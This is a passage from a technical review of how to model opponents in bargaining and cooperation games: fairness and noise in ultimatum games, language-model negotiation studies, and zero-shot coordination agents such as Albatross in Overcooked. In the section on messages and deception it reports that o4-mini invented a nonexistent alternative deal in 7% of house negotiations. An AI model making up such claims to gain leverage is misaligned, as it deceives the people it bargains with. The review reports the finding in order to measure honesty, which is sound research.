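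Fairness affects the best offer more than noise does in this example. A responder who subtracts half the gap but never errs accepts 3 and rejects 2, so the best offer is 3. Adding noise at a precision of 1 raises the best offer by one unit, from 1 to 2 for the selfish responder and from 3 to 4 for the fair-minded one. A dislike of inequality raises it by two units, with or without noise.

The best offer also depends on the weight on envy. With a precision of 1, the best offer is 3 if the responder subtracts a quarter of the gap, and 5 if it subtracts twice the gap. Guilt makes no difference to offers of 5 or less, because they never put the responder ahead.

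People also differ. If half of all responders are selfish and the other half subtract half the gap between the two shares from their own, a proposer that can't tell which kind it faces should offer 3. That is not the best offer to either kind alone, but it earns 5.89 on average, slightly more than the 5.80 from offering 4.

### Telling fairness from noise

A tester who looks at too few offers can easily confuse the two. Suppose the data contain only offers of 3, and people accept 73% of them. The fair-minded responder in the table and a selfish responder with a precision of one third both fit these data exactly. Under the selfish model, people would accept an offer of 2 about 66% of the time, and 2 would be the best offer. If the people are really fair-minded, they accept 2 only 27% of the time, and an agent that follows the selfish model earns 2.15 when it could have earned 5.72.

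A selfish logit responder accepts every positive offer more than half the time, whatever its precision, because accepting always pays more than rejecting. So if most people reject a very low offer, such as 1 or 2, noise alone can't explain the rejections.

Random errors are harder to tell apart from a wish for equal shares in alternating-offer games, where the first player's offers are often the main evidence. Selfish players who make no errors would offer whatever sum remains after a rejection, so their offers should rise one for one with that sum. Random errors pull the average offer towards the middle of the range, raising low offers and lowering high ones. A wish for equal shares has much the same effect because it pulls offers towards an even split. Either could explain why real offers rise less than one for one with the remaining sum.

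Goeree and Holt (2000), in *Asymmetric inequality aversion and noisy behavior in alternating-offer bargaining games*, designed an experiment to distinguish inequality aversion from noisy behavior. They gave the players in a two-stage game unequal fixed payments. A selfish player should ignore these payments, with or without logit noise, because they don't depend on how the bargaining goes. But the payments change which offer would leave the players with equal earnings.

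An example with invented numbers shows how this works. In both cases the players start with 10 units to divide.

| | Remaining after a rejection | First player's fixed payment | Second player's fixed payment | Selfish prediction | Offer that equalises earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Selfish players should offer more in the second case, and players who want equal earnings should offer less. Noise would shrink the difference between the selfish players' offers but should not reverse their order.

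In Goeree and Holt's data, first offers fell as the remaining sum rose, the reverse of what selfish play predicts. They then estimated envy, guilt and logit error together. All three were statistically significant, and the combined model reproduced the downward relationship. This is strong evidence that a selfish opponent with added noise is the wrong stand-in for people in this kind of game. It is weaker evidence for any particular envy and guilt weights, which may depend on the participants and the stakes.

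A concern for fairness can also make a deliberate move look like a mistake. Suppose the second player in a two-stage game values an outcome at its own payoff minus half the gap between the two players' payoffs. It is offered 3 units out of 10, and 4 units will remain if it refuses. Accepting is worth 1 to this player, while an even split of the remaining 4 is worth 2 because there is no gap. It therefore rejects the offer and proposes the even split. Under a model that assumes selfish players, this choice is an error that loses one unit, so a tester who fits such a model will underestimate the player's precision.

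The same confusion can affect proposers. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi reanalysed an experiment in which 40 pairs of students played the ultimatum game and another 40 played the dictator game, where the receiver must accept whatever they are given. They assign each proposer a "temperature", which is higher for those who give more, and count hotter players as less rational. They report that temperatures from one game predict offers in the other fairly well.

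However, 40% of the dictators gave between 50 and 60 of their 100 points. A selfish logit player is always more likely to give a smaller amount than a larger one, so at most about 11% of its gifts would fall in that range, whatever its precision. A preference for equal shares explains the peak at half much more naturally. In the ultimatum game, 57.5% of proposers made offers in the same range. Some may have given more there because the other player could refuse, although the difference is only seven people.

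The mistake would matter to anyone who built an opponent this way. At the highest temperatures in Madadi Asl and Sadeghi's model, all offers are equally likely, so the opponent, unlike someone who wants an even split, would offer 90 points as often as 50.

Testing whether fairness weights carry over from one game to another requires data from the same people in several games. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) collected such data in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, using ultimatum, dictator, prisoner's dilemma and public-good games. A tester who has only ultimatum data should be cautious about using the fitted weights in, say, a trading game.

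### People, language models and Bayesian agents in one trading game

Total scores can hide differences in bargaining style that a realistic opponent would expose. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same game.

Three players each start with 10 chips of every colour, in games with two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for each of the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing to trade one colour for another, and each has three turns. The other two decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, the computer picks one of them at random to trade with. A player's surplus is the gain in the value of its chips over the game, and the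 human participants could earn theirs as a bonus.

The people played 144 games in groups of three. Qian and colleagues then repeated these games, with the same starting conditions, using groups of a single kind of artificial agent. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. The Bayesian agents keep a probability for each set of values the others might have. They propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves, assuming the others accept any trade that benefits them. After each response, they rule out the values that don't fit it.

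As a benchmark, the researchers calculated the largest total surplus that full information would allow without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. The groups differed in how much of it they achieved and in how they traded:

| Group | Share of the largest possible surplus | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asks for more chips than it gives, and often fails |
| People | 54–69%, together with GPT-4o | Close to one chip for one chip |
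| GPT-4o | 54–69%, together with people | Gives more chips than it asks for, and usually succeeds |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Gives more chips than it asks for |

A model can score about as well as people while bargaining differently. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%. But the language models often offered several chips for one and sometimes proposed trades that would have lost them money, whereas people mostly proposed trades that would benefit themselves.

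The totals can match because they don't depend on price. Suppose a seller values a blue chip at $0.20, a buyer values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If the blue chip changes hands, the group gains $0.70 at any price. For one green chip, the seller gains $0.30 and the buyer $0.40. For two, the seller gains $0.80 and the buyer loses $0.10, but the total is still $0.70. A generous agent therefore doesn't lower the total when it plays copies of itself, and it receives the same generosity in return.

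Qian and colleagues also checked whether a better opportunity came up after each move. This hindsight regret differs from the regret defined earlier because it uses information the player didn't have at the time. GPT-4o often traded away chips early and then lacked them when a better trade appeared. People more often had the chips for a better trade but didn't make it.

Qian and colleagues interpret the human preference for one-for-one trades as a fairness norm. That is plausible, but swapping equal numbers of chips doesn't mean both players gain equally, because they value the colours differently. One-for-one is also the easiest trade to think of. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that people may have used simple rules of this kind, noting that participants found the four-colour game no more tiring than the two-colour one. The ultimatum game gives clearer evidence about fairness because both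 players know what each unit is worth.

No human played against an artificial agent in this study, so the Bayesian agents' high score is weak evidence of how they would do with people. Their main assumption, that others accept any profitable trade, was correct in groups of Bayesian agents. Suppose a person values blue chips at $0.45 and a Bayesian agent offers one green chip for one blue. The person would gain 5 cents but refuses because the terms seem stingy. The agent concludes that blue chips are worth at least $0.50 to this person and rules out the true value for the rest of the game. This weakness would appear against a logit opponent that cares about fairness, but not against a selfish one that always chooses its most profitable option.

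### Opening prices, concessions and knowledge of the other side

More recent studies of language models have looked at how the models reach a price as well as the price itself. They consistently find that the opening price has a strong influence, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models released in 2025. A buyer and a seller bargained over an item for up to ten rounds, each with a private limit on the price. When a deal was possible, the surplus was the difference between the two limits. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened by asking for about three times its minimum price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It then made large concessions, closed 95.6% of the possible deals and captured 77% of the surplus in them.

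Conceding quickly did not help buyers reach agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up about two thirds of its remaining surplus in each round, more than any other buyer. It ended with the smallest share of the surplus among buyers, 24.3%, and the lowest deal rate, 86.4%. Five models are too few to establish that fast concessions cause lost deals. Every model's prompt also recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so the study shows how well the models followed this advice, not how they would bargain without it.

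A selfish logit responder in an ultimatum game would be a poor opponent for studying tactics such as opening with an extreme price. It judges each offer only by its own payoff, so the opening price can't offend it or change what it will accept later. The test will underrate an agent that opens high if such openings mainly draw people towards the agent's price, and overrate it if they mainly offend people.

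*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can benefit from knowing what the other side wants. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each side had its own random priorities, and in some trials one or both also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. A score of 0 meant that a deal was no better for that side than walking away, and 1 meant that it was the side's ideal deal.

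Telling the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%. The models' written reasoning showed that informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly. However, when they conceded something the other side wanted, they typically gained nothing on their own priorities in return. The final price of a sedan was closely related to the first price either side mentioned and only weakly related to how much the two sides cared about price.

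The researchers then required both sides to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted for it. This made no measurable difference to efficiency, but it raised the share of failed negotiations among informed agents from 13% to 20%. Forecasting an opponent accurately is therefore not enough to bargain well, so bargaining tests should also score forecasts and actions separately.

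*LLM Rationalis* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled on $230,000, the midpoint. Two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, typically settled on $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus.

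In further trials, Shah and colleagues varied each side's time pressure and the quality of its alternatives to a deal. A buyer with good alternatives and plenty of time should get a lower price. But with full information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled on $235,000 whether the buyer or the seller was in a strong position.

They conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but the study can't support so broad a claim. Each model negotiated only with itself, so a price of $225,000 was a complete success for one copy and a complete failure for the other. Bergemann and colleagues paired every model with every other and found large, fairly consistent differences, with o3 first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second as both buyers and sellers.

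A strong opponent can reveal weaknesses that self-play hides. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues set nine versions of language models against one another and against other kinds of bargainer, some of them hand-written. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Such an opponent is less realistic than a logit responder with a preference for fairness, but it is a good test of whether an agent gives in to an opponent that never concedes.

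### Messages, promises, deception and reputation

In most real negotiations, people talk. The responder models in this section react only to offers, so neither a good argument nor an insult affects their response. Bergemann and colleagues separate offers from messages by giving their agents one command to make a binding offer and another to send a message, so a price mentioned in a message is clearly not a commitment. With this setup, a tester could run the same agent against a formal opponent that reads only the offers and against one that also reads the messages, then compare the results to see how much the messages contribute.

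Pressure from the opponent is one reason to make this comparison. GPT-4.1, acting as the seller, accepted a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 in which no profitable deal was possible. Bergemann and colleagues suspect that aggressive bargaining by o3 caused these losses, but the seller received o3's messages and offers together, so the results don't show whether the messages or the offers had this effect.

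A model of promises and threats must attach consequences to them. One simple method is to subtract a penalty from the opponent's payoff when it breaks its word. Suppose a selfish responder with a precision of 1 threatens to reject any offer below 4, and the penalty for backing down is 2 units. It then accepts an offer of 3 about 73% of the time, compared with 95% if it had made no threat. The tester would need human data to set the size of the penalty, and would probably have to restrict the opponent to a short list of messages so that software can detect when the opponent has broken its word.

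The effect of a lie depends on whether the listener believes it. In Shah and colleagues' house negotiations, o4-mini invented an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. An opponent that ignores messages can neither believe such a lie nor detect it and walk away, so an agent's payoff against it is no evidence of whether the agent bargains honestly. The tester can check honesty directly by comparing the agent's claims with the private information it received.

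Reputation gives people a further reason to reject low offers. Suppose a selfish responder plays a series of ultimatum games and later proposers can see its past choices. It loses 1 unit by rejecting an offer of 1, but gains 3 if the next proposer then offers 4 instead of 1. A tester who estimates envy from such a series will overestimate it, because some of the rejections are meant to raise later offers. One-shot games between strangers avoid this problem, but a model fitted to them leaves out this motive, which may matter a great deal between a company and its regular supplier. Some artificial bargainers, such as the one in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022), adjust to a partner over many rounds, but a fixed responder responds to a given offer the same way in every round.

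## Can an agent cooperate with partners of unknown skill?

An agent that meets a new partner doesn't know the partner's skill or habits, and the right move can depend on both. AI researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for the ability to work well with such a partner without practicing together first. Much of the research on this uses *Overcooked*, the soup-cooking game from the first section, in which both cooks share the reward for every soup they deliver.

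### Why practice with copies is not enough

An agent that practises only with copies of itself learns only its own conventions. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the free squares form a single loop, so both cooks have to walk round it in the same direction. When Zhang and colleagues trained several agents separately, some learned to prefer clockwise and others anticlockwise. Each agent could work with a copy of itself, but agents with opposite preferences got in each other's way.

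An agent can also fail because a situation is unfamiliar, even when success doesn't depend on a shared convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob could always name the animal correctly. But when the researchers trained ten pairs separately, each Bob learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice tended to light, and it failed with other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with all of them.

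A copy is also always as skilled as the agent, so the agent gets little practice at covering for a weaker partner. In *PECAN*, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained their agent with partners of low, medium and high skill, and added a classifier that assigns a new partner to one of these levels from records of that partner's earlier games. The agent's score dropped sharply when they gave it a random or deliberately wrong label, so it was using the label to decide how to play.

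### How Albatross works

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) replaced the three levels with a continuous scale, the precision λ of a quantal responder. Its system, Albatross, builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining self-play with search. Albatross has two neural networks, which are trained one after the other without human data.

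The first is a proxy network that learns to play like a partner of any given precision. Each training game starts with a λ drawn at random from a scale of 0 (random play) to 10 (nearly optimal play). At each step, the program lists the players' possible combinations of moves and builds a payoff table by using the network to estimate the value of the positions they lead to. It solves the table for the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) at that λ, and the network learns to reproduce the solution. After training, the network can give move probabilities for a new position at any λ on the scale.

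The second is a response network that learns to play with such partners. It receives the position and every other player's λ, and the finished proxy network supplies those players' moves. The response network learns a logit response with a fixed, high precision instead of an exact best response. An exact best response is an unstable training target because a tiny change in estimated values can flip it between two moves that are almost equally good.

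The proxy network could be useful to testers on its own. Most calculations in the earlier sections need a game small enough to solve, and *Overcooked* is far too large. Even there, the proxy network provides an opponent with known move probabilities and an adjustable λ. A response network can estimate the best reply to this opponent, so regret is approximate rather than exact. The method also needs a simulator that can look ahead through all the players' combined moves, which grow exponentially in number with the number of players. Mahlau and colleagues note that Albatross can't run on Melting Pot, which doesn't allow this kind of planning.

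### Estimating λ during play

When Albatross meets a stranger, it estimates λ from the partner's moves by maximum likelihood, as researchers do when they fit these models to human data. After K moves, the logarithm of the likelihood is:

L(λ) = Σₖ [λ·Uₖ(aₖ) − ln Σ exp(λ·Uₖ(b))]

Here aₖ is the partner's k-th move, Uₖ(b) is the expected payoff to the partner of action b in that situation, and the inner sum runs over all the actions it could have taken. Each term is the logarithm of the logit formula. The slope of the curve is easier to interpret:

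Slope = Σₖ [Uₖ(aₖ) − Σ P(b)·Uₖ(b)]

P(b) is the probability of action b at the λ under consideration. The slope is positive if the partner's moves have higher expected payoffs than a player with that λ would get on average, which means the estimate should go up. If the slope is negative, the estimate should go down. The curve has no false peaks, so the program can find the best λ by repeatedly halving the range.

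Suppose a partner is sure that the agent will hunt stag, so hunting stag is worth 4 to the partner and hunting hare is worth 3. The partner hunts stag in eight of ten rounds, for an average payoff of 3.8. The predicted average is 3.73 at a precision (λ) of 1 and 3.95 at a precision of 3. It matches the observed average at a λ of about 1.39, where the partner hunts stag 80% of the time and the agent should hunt stag too. If the partner had hunted stag only seven times, the estimated λ would be 0.85 and the agent should hunt hare.

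One choice out of ten can therefore change the best reply. The best reply changes at λ = 1.1, and the estimate of 1.39 has a standard error of about 0.8 after ten moves and 0.5 after thirty. In the games that Mahlau and colleagues tested, the estimate settled within 20 to 30 steps. They acknowledge that the method may not suit shorter games, and suggest starting from prior information such as a player's place on a leaderboard. The formula also assumes that λ stays constant, which isn't true of partners who learn during play.

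A more serious difficulty is that U depends on what the partner expects the other players to do, which the agent can't observe. Albatross assumes that the partner expects them to play as the proxy network does at its highest λ. If there are several good ways to play, Albatross can underestimate the skill of a partner that follows an unfamiliar convention.

This can go badly wrong in the stag hunt. Albatross's equilibrium solver starts from random play, and at a λ of 10 this leads it to the equilibrium in which both players hunt hare. Judged against that equilibrium, a partner who always hunts stag makes the worse choice every time, so Albatross estimates its λ as 0, which means random play. The best reply to random play is to hunt hare, so Albatross would keep hunting hare even though its partner always hunts stag.

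### Results in Battlesnake and Overcooked

In Battlesnake, two or four snakes move at the same time on a grid. A snake dies if it hits a wall or a snake's body, and the longer snake survives a head-on collision. Mahlau and colleagues trained Albatross and a version of AlphaZero for the same amount of time and tested both against search programs of varying strength. Albatross scored higher, usually by the widest margin against weak programs, but its lead disappeared as the opponents became stronger. AlphaZero plays as if its opponents were near-perfect, so it does not fully exploit their mistakes.

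In one two-player version, Albatross's margin over AlphaZero was widest against programs of medium strength, whose moves were too imperfect for AlphaZero to predict well but good enough to win some games. These programs err because they search too little, and their mistakes don't follow the logit formula, so the result is encouraging evidence that Albatross can handle opponents that don't fit its model exactly. In a cooperative version, in which four snakes try to keep the whole group alive, Albatross was only slightly ahead of AlphaZero with weak partners.

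The *Overcooked* test used five kitchens, with a partner trained to imitate recorded human play. Albatross scored 37.6% more on average than PECAN, the previous best system, and beat all the other methods in four of the kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass every ingredient to the other over a counter.

Albatross had the highest average score in five of six tests with scripted partners whose habits had nothing to do with payoffs, such as one that left dishes all over the kitchen. Two of those leads were small. When the researchers gave the response network a fixed λ, small errors in its value hardly affected the score, but greatly overestimating the partner's skill lowered it significantly.

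The imitator is a weak substitute for people. In 58% of the recorded human actions, the player did nothing, and Mahlau and colleagues suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react. An imitator trained on these records mostly stands still. Mahlau and colleagues therefore followed Lou and colleagues in removing the option to stay in place and keeping Carroll and colleagues' rule that forces a random move when the imitator gets stuck. As a result, the imitator never chooses to wait, even when a sensible person would let the other cook pass. Its random moves may also make it resemble Albatross's noisy training partners more than a person would.

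The 37.6% gain therefore shows that Albatross works well with one altered program, but not that people would cooperate well with it or that it would estimate their skill accurately. A skilled but slow player would do nothing on many steps, and the estimator would probably count many of these pauses as poor moves. Albatross might then do the whole job itself when it could have relied on the partner.

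Lou and colleagues tested PECAN with 15 people, who scored higher with it than with the earlier systems and rated it as more adaptable than the strongest of them. When a player blocked the way to one pile of onions, the older agent waited, while PECAN used the other pile.

### Does the partner respond to the agent?

Albatross assumes that a noisy partner plays its part in a QRE, responding to its own idea of normal play rather than to what the agent actually does. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite assumption. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the agent commits to the strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff, given that the noisy player will make a quantal response to that strategy.

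The difference can affect whether two hunters cooperate. The table shows the agent's expected payoff in the stag hunt when its partner has a precision of 2.

| The partner responds to | Agent always hunts stag | Agent always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual strategy | 3.52 | 3 |
| Normal play, as in QRE | 0.01 | 3 |

Always hunting stag benefits the agent if its partner knows it will do so, because the partner then hunts stag 88% of the time. If the partner expects normal play, it hunts stag only 0.3% of the time, and the agent gets almost nothing.

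Mahlau and colleagues argue that a stranger can't respond to a strategy it has never seen. Milec and colleagues address the same concern, arguing that players can learn a strategy by observing it or playing against it. Albatross's assumption better suits a first meeting, while the Stackelberg assumption fits a widely used agent whose habits are well known. A tester who reports an opponent's λ also needs to state what the opponent knows about the tested agent.

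The agent also has to consider how changing its own strategy would change the partner's play. At a precision of 2, always hunting hare is a best response to the play it produces in the partner, because a partner who knows the agent hunts hare rarely hunts stag. Milec and colleagues call this kind of stable point a quantal Nash equilibrium. Always hunting stag is another, with a higher payoff. Milec and colleagues also prove that in some zero-sum games, a quantal Nash strategy gets a lower payoff against a noisy player than an ordinary Nash strategy.

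Finding the best commitment is computationally hard in games with several moves and hidden information, so the researchers developed approximations. One of these computes a strategy against an opponent that sometimes makes quantal responses and sometimes best responses. They tested it on a version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. The table shows how much each strategy won from a noisy player and lost to a perfect one, compared with the result when both sides play perfectly.

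| Strategy | Extra winnings from a noisy player | Extra losses to a perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Nash | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Approximate quantal Nash | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Computed against a mixture of noisy and perfect responses | 2.412 | 3.849 |

The last strategy won about twice as much as Nash against the noisy player but lost over 30 times as much against the perfect player. If a test used only noisy opponents, this strategy would score well despite its risk, so the test should also include some very precise opponents.

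### Helping a weak partner or exploiting one

An estimate of λ can help an agent support a weak partner when they share a reward, or take advantage of a weak opponent when they don't. In one kitchen, Albatross's partner has the shorter route to the serving counter. If Albatross estimates that the partner is skilled, it leaves the finished soup to the partner and starts on the next one. If it estimates that the partner plays at random, it fetches a dish and serves the soup itself. In Battlesnake, Albatross uses the same method to beat weak players more often.

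In bargaining, a proposer's best offer depends on the responder's precision. The best offer to the noisy selfish responder in the previous section, who had a precision of 1, was 2 units out of 10. If the responder's precision is only 0.2, it accepts an offer of nothing 50% of the time, an offer of 1 about 55% of the time and an offer of 2 about 60% of the time. Each extra unit offered lowers the proposer's expected payoff despite the higher chance of acceptance, so the best offer is nothing. The less precise responder receives a worse offer because its answer depends less on what the proposer offers.

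An agent that maximizes its own payoff by exploiting a weak partner has zero regret. To detect exploitation, a tester should record the partner's payoff at each level of precision as well as the agent's regret. Mahlau and colleagues caution that developers should consider whether estimating a person's rationality is appropriate in a given application.

### Are human imitators varied enough?

An imitator usually represents one average style of play, while real partners differ in style as well as skill. To get more variety, Wang and colleagues trained partners that receive the normal reward for soup plus bonuses or penalties for particular events in the kitchen. They then trained a best response to each partner and selected the partners whose best responses differed most. If two partners behave differently but have the same best response, the second adds little to the test.

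An agent's score with a partner is its reward divided by the reward the trained best response gets with that partner. This is similar to regret but is a ratio, so a weak partner doesn't count for less just because no agent could get much reward with it.

The researchers then ranked five training methods by how well their agents played with real people and compared this ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely.

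| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' varied partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human imitators | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, testing with the imitators swapped the methods that ranked first and third with people, so a developer who relied on them would have picked the third-best method. In Coordination Ring, the imitators did as well as the varied partners. This is modest evidence that variety helps, since it covers only five methods and two kitchens. Self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, as it did with people, so even a poor set of partners can identify a very weak method.

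Wang and colleagues also found that agents achieved a smaller share of the possible score with more skilled partners. They suggest that the training populations contain too few different kinds of expert. The quantal response model offers a reason why training might need more variety among experts. All players with a λ of 0 behave alike, but at high values there can be several equilibria, so two equally precise partners may follow different conventions that varying λ alone won't cover.

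### Unfamiliar situations or failed coordination?

A low score with strangers doesn't show why an agent failed. To investigate this, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately on each of the original *Overcooked* kitchens and paired them with one another. They then repeated the training, changing only the starting positions, which they took from partway through games between separately trained agents. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves.

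The table gives average scores with copies and with strangers.

| Kitchen | Standard training: copies | Standard training: strangers | Added positions: copies | Added positions: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

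In the first two kitchens, agents already had almost no difficulty playing with strangers. In the other three, their scores with strangers improved greatly even though they had never practised with one. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations and is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

That conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap between copies and strangers almost disappeared, but less so for Coordination Ring, where it fell only from 118 to 71. Part of the remaining gap may come from real conventions, such as which way to walk round the loop. The added positions also came from games between strangers, so they gave the agents some indirect experience of other agents' habits.

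This finding also suggests another explanation for Albatross's success. A proxy network with a low λ reaches many different positions, as the Alice who presses buttons at random does, and the response network learns to continue from them. Part of the 37.6% gain may come from this wider experience rather than from estimating the partner's skill. Albatross's score drops when it greatly overestimates λ, which shows that the estimate matters but not how much of the gain it explains.

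Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which wider experience isn't enough for agents to cooperate well with strangers. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see which recipe to make. In one layout, the cooks must develop a way to signal the recipe during play, using feedback on whether they delivered the right soup. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with copies of themselves and −30 with strangers. The extra starting positions raised the score with strangers only to −12, and the best of the four methods tested reached 23. An estimate of λ would help little here, because it can indicate that a partner is skilled but not what the partner means by putting an onion on the counter.

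### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partner and the kitchen during training. They trained a group of self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each agent. They then trained a new agent with this group, again across many kitchens, and had it predict the next moment of the game. To predict well, it had to anticipate what its partner would do.

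The researchers compared the new agent with one trained by self-play across varied environments, using a simple task where two agents must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal locations, the self-play agent scored about half as much as the new agent. The new agent also did best on average in the five original kitchens and in 100 generated ones, although it hadn't trained in any of them.

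It also scored highest with the 73 human participants, who rated it the most adaptable of the agents. That experiment used Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where Gessler and colleagues' added positions left the largest gaps.

The agent seems to learn to estimate its partner's skill, although it has no formula for doing so. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal state whether a partner came from the early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When the partners were people, the classifier's output loosely matched how much *Overcooked* experience they reported. The agent also adapted its actions to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, but took it to another pot to complete a soup if the partner was a beginner.

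Unlike Albatross, this agent can learn things about a partner that a single number doesn't capture. But Zhang and colleagues found that its internal state reflected general skill more than a particular partner's intentions. By their measure, its training partners were less varied than those of two competing methods, yet it outscored both. Variety among kitchens may therefore explain much of its success, which would fit the finding that unfamiliar situations cause many failures.

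A tester can separate the effects of the partner's skill and the kitchen by pairing an agent with partners at several values of λ, in both familiar and unfamiliar kitchens. If the agent does well with every partner in familiar kitchens but fails with all of them in unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar kitchens are the problem. If it fails only with low-λ partners, in both kinds of kitchen, it hasn't learned to work with weak partners.

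## Do the models describe AI opponents as well as human ones?

A deployed agent will negotiate and cooperate with other AI systems as well as with people. The parameter values in the earlier sections came from human choices, so an opponent built from them can represent an AI system only if that system plays much as people do. Researchers have tried to estimate reasoning depth or precision (λ) directly for language models, but so far the estimates vary too much with the game, prompt and settings to give a typical value.

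### Reasoning depth in 13 games

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues tested 22 language models on 13 small games, including contests, coordination games, social dilemmas and games with hidden information. Each model played each game 30 times. They then fitted truncated QRE, which works much like the quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH), with τ again the average number of reasoning steps. The main difference is that precision rises with the level, so if level 1 has a precision of 1, level 2 has 2.

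Jia and colleagues use τ as their measure of strategic sophistication. The table gives their estimates for four models in four of the games.

| Language model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Social dilemma | Hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.95 |
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 4.23 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 4.23 |

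A tester who wanted an opponent resembling o1 would have to choose between an average of almost five steps and almost none.

Some of this variation probably comes from the games, because in several of them players at different levels make the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives the higher payoff, so players at every level above 0 defect, and τ depends only on how often a model defects. An estimate of 0.14 puts 87% of players at level 0 and corresponds to defecting 50–57% of the time. A model that cooperates on purpose gets the same low τ as one that chooses at random.

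The cooperation game has a similar problem. With the payoffs Jia and colleagues print, two cooperators get 8 each, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. Playing safe earns 7 if the other player cooperates and 5 if not. Against a partner who chooses at random, cooperating earns 4 on average and playing safe earns 6, so every level above 0 plays safe, as in the stag hunt. Under this model, a player with a high τ in this game almost never cooperates.

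In their example with hidden payoffs, one action is better whatever the other player does and whichever payoffs apply. If a language model picks that action all 30 times, the fit keeps improving however high τ goes, so the estimate depends on where the fitting program stops. This may explain why five models share the value 4.225 in these games, and why o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 have identical estimates in six of the 13.

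The models' written explanations also give reason to doubt that τ measures depth of reasoning. In nearly every explanation Jia and colleagues collected from o1, the model compared the worst outcome of each action and chose the action with the best guaranteed payoff. This is one of Wright and Leyton-Brown's level-0 rules, yet o1 has the highest τ in the study, 4.74, in a competitive game where the rule works well.

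The comparison with people covers only one game, in which six language models had a higher estimated depth than the human participants. Giving a model a persona also changed its estimated depth. For example, GPT-4o's rose when the prompt described it as female, although the payoffs stayed the same.

### One family of models at six sizes

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by a single researcher, avoids differences between developers by testing only Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It tests each size with and without instruction training, at five sampling temperatures and two degrees of numerical compression, and with three wordings of the prompt. It then compares the results from these 360 combinations with published human data.

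One of the two games is a guessing contest in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level 0 guesses 50 on average, level 1 guesses 33 and level 2 guesses 22. Human guesses spread over several levels, while each Qwen model concentrated on one or two numbers. At every temperature, the largest model guessed 44.44, which is between level 0 and level 1 on this scale. But 44.44 is also 100 multiplied by two thirds twice, so the same guess could count as two steps of reasoning.

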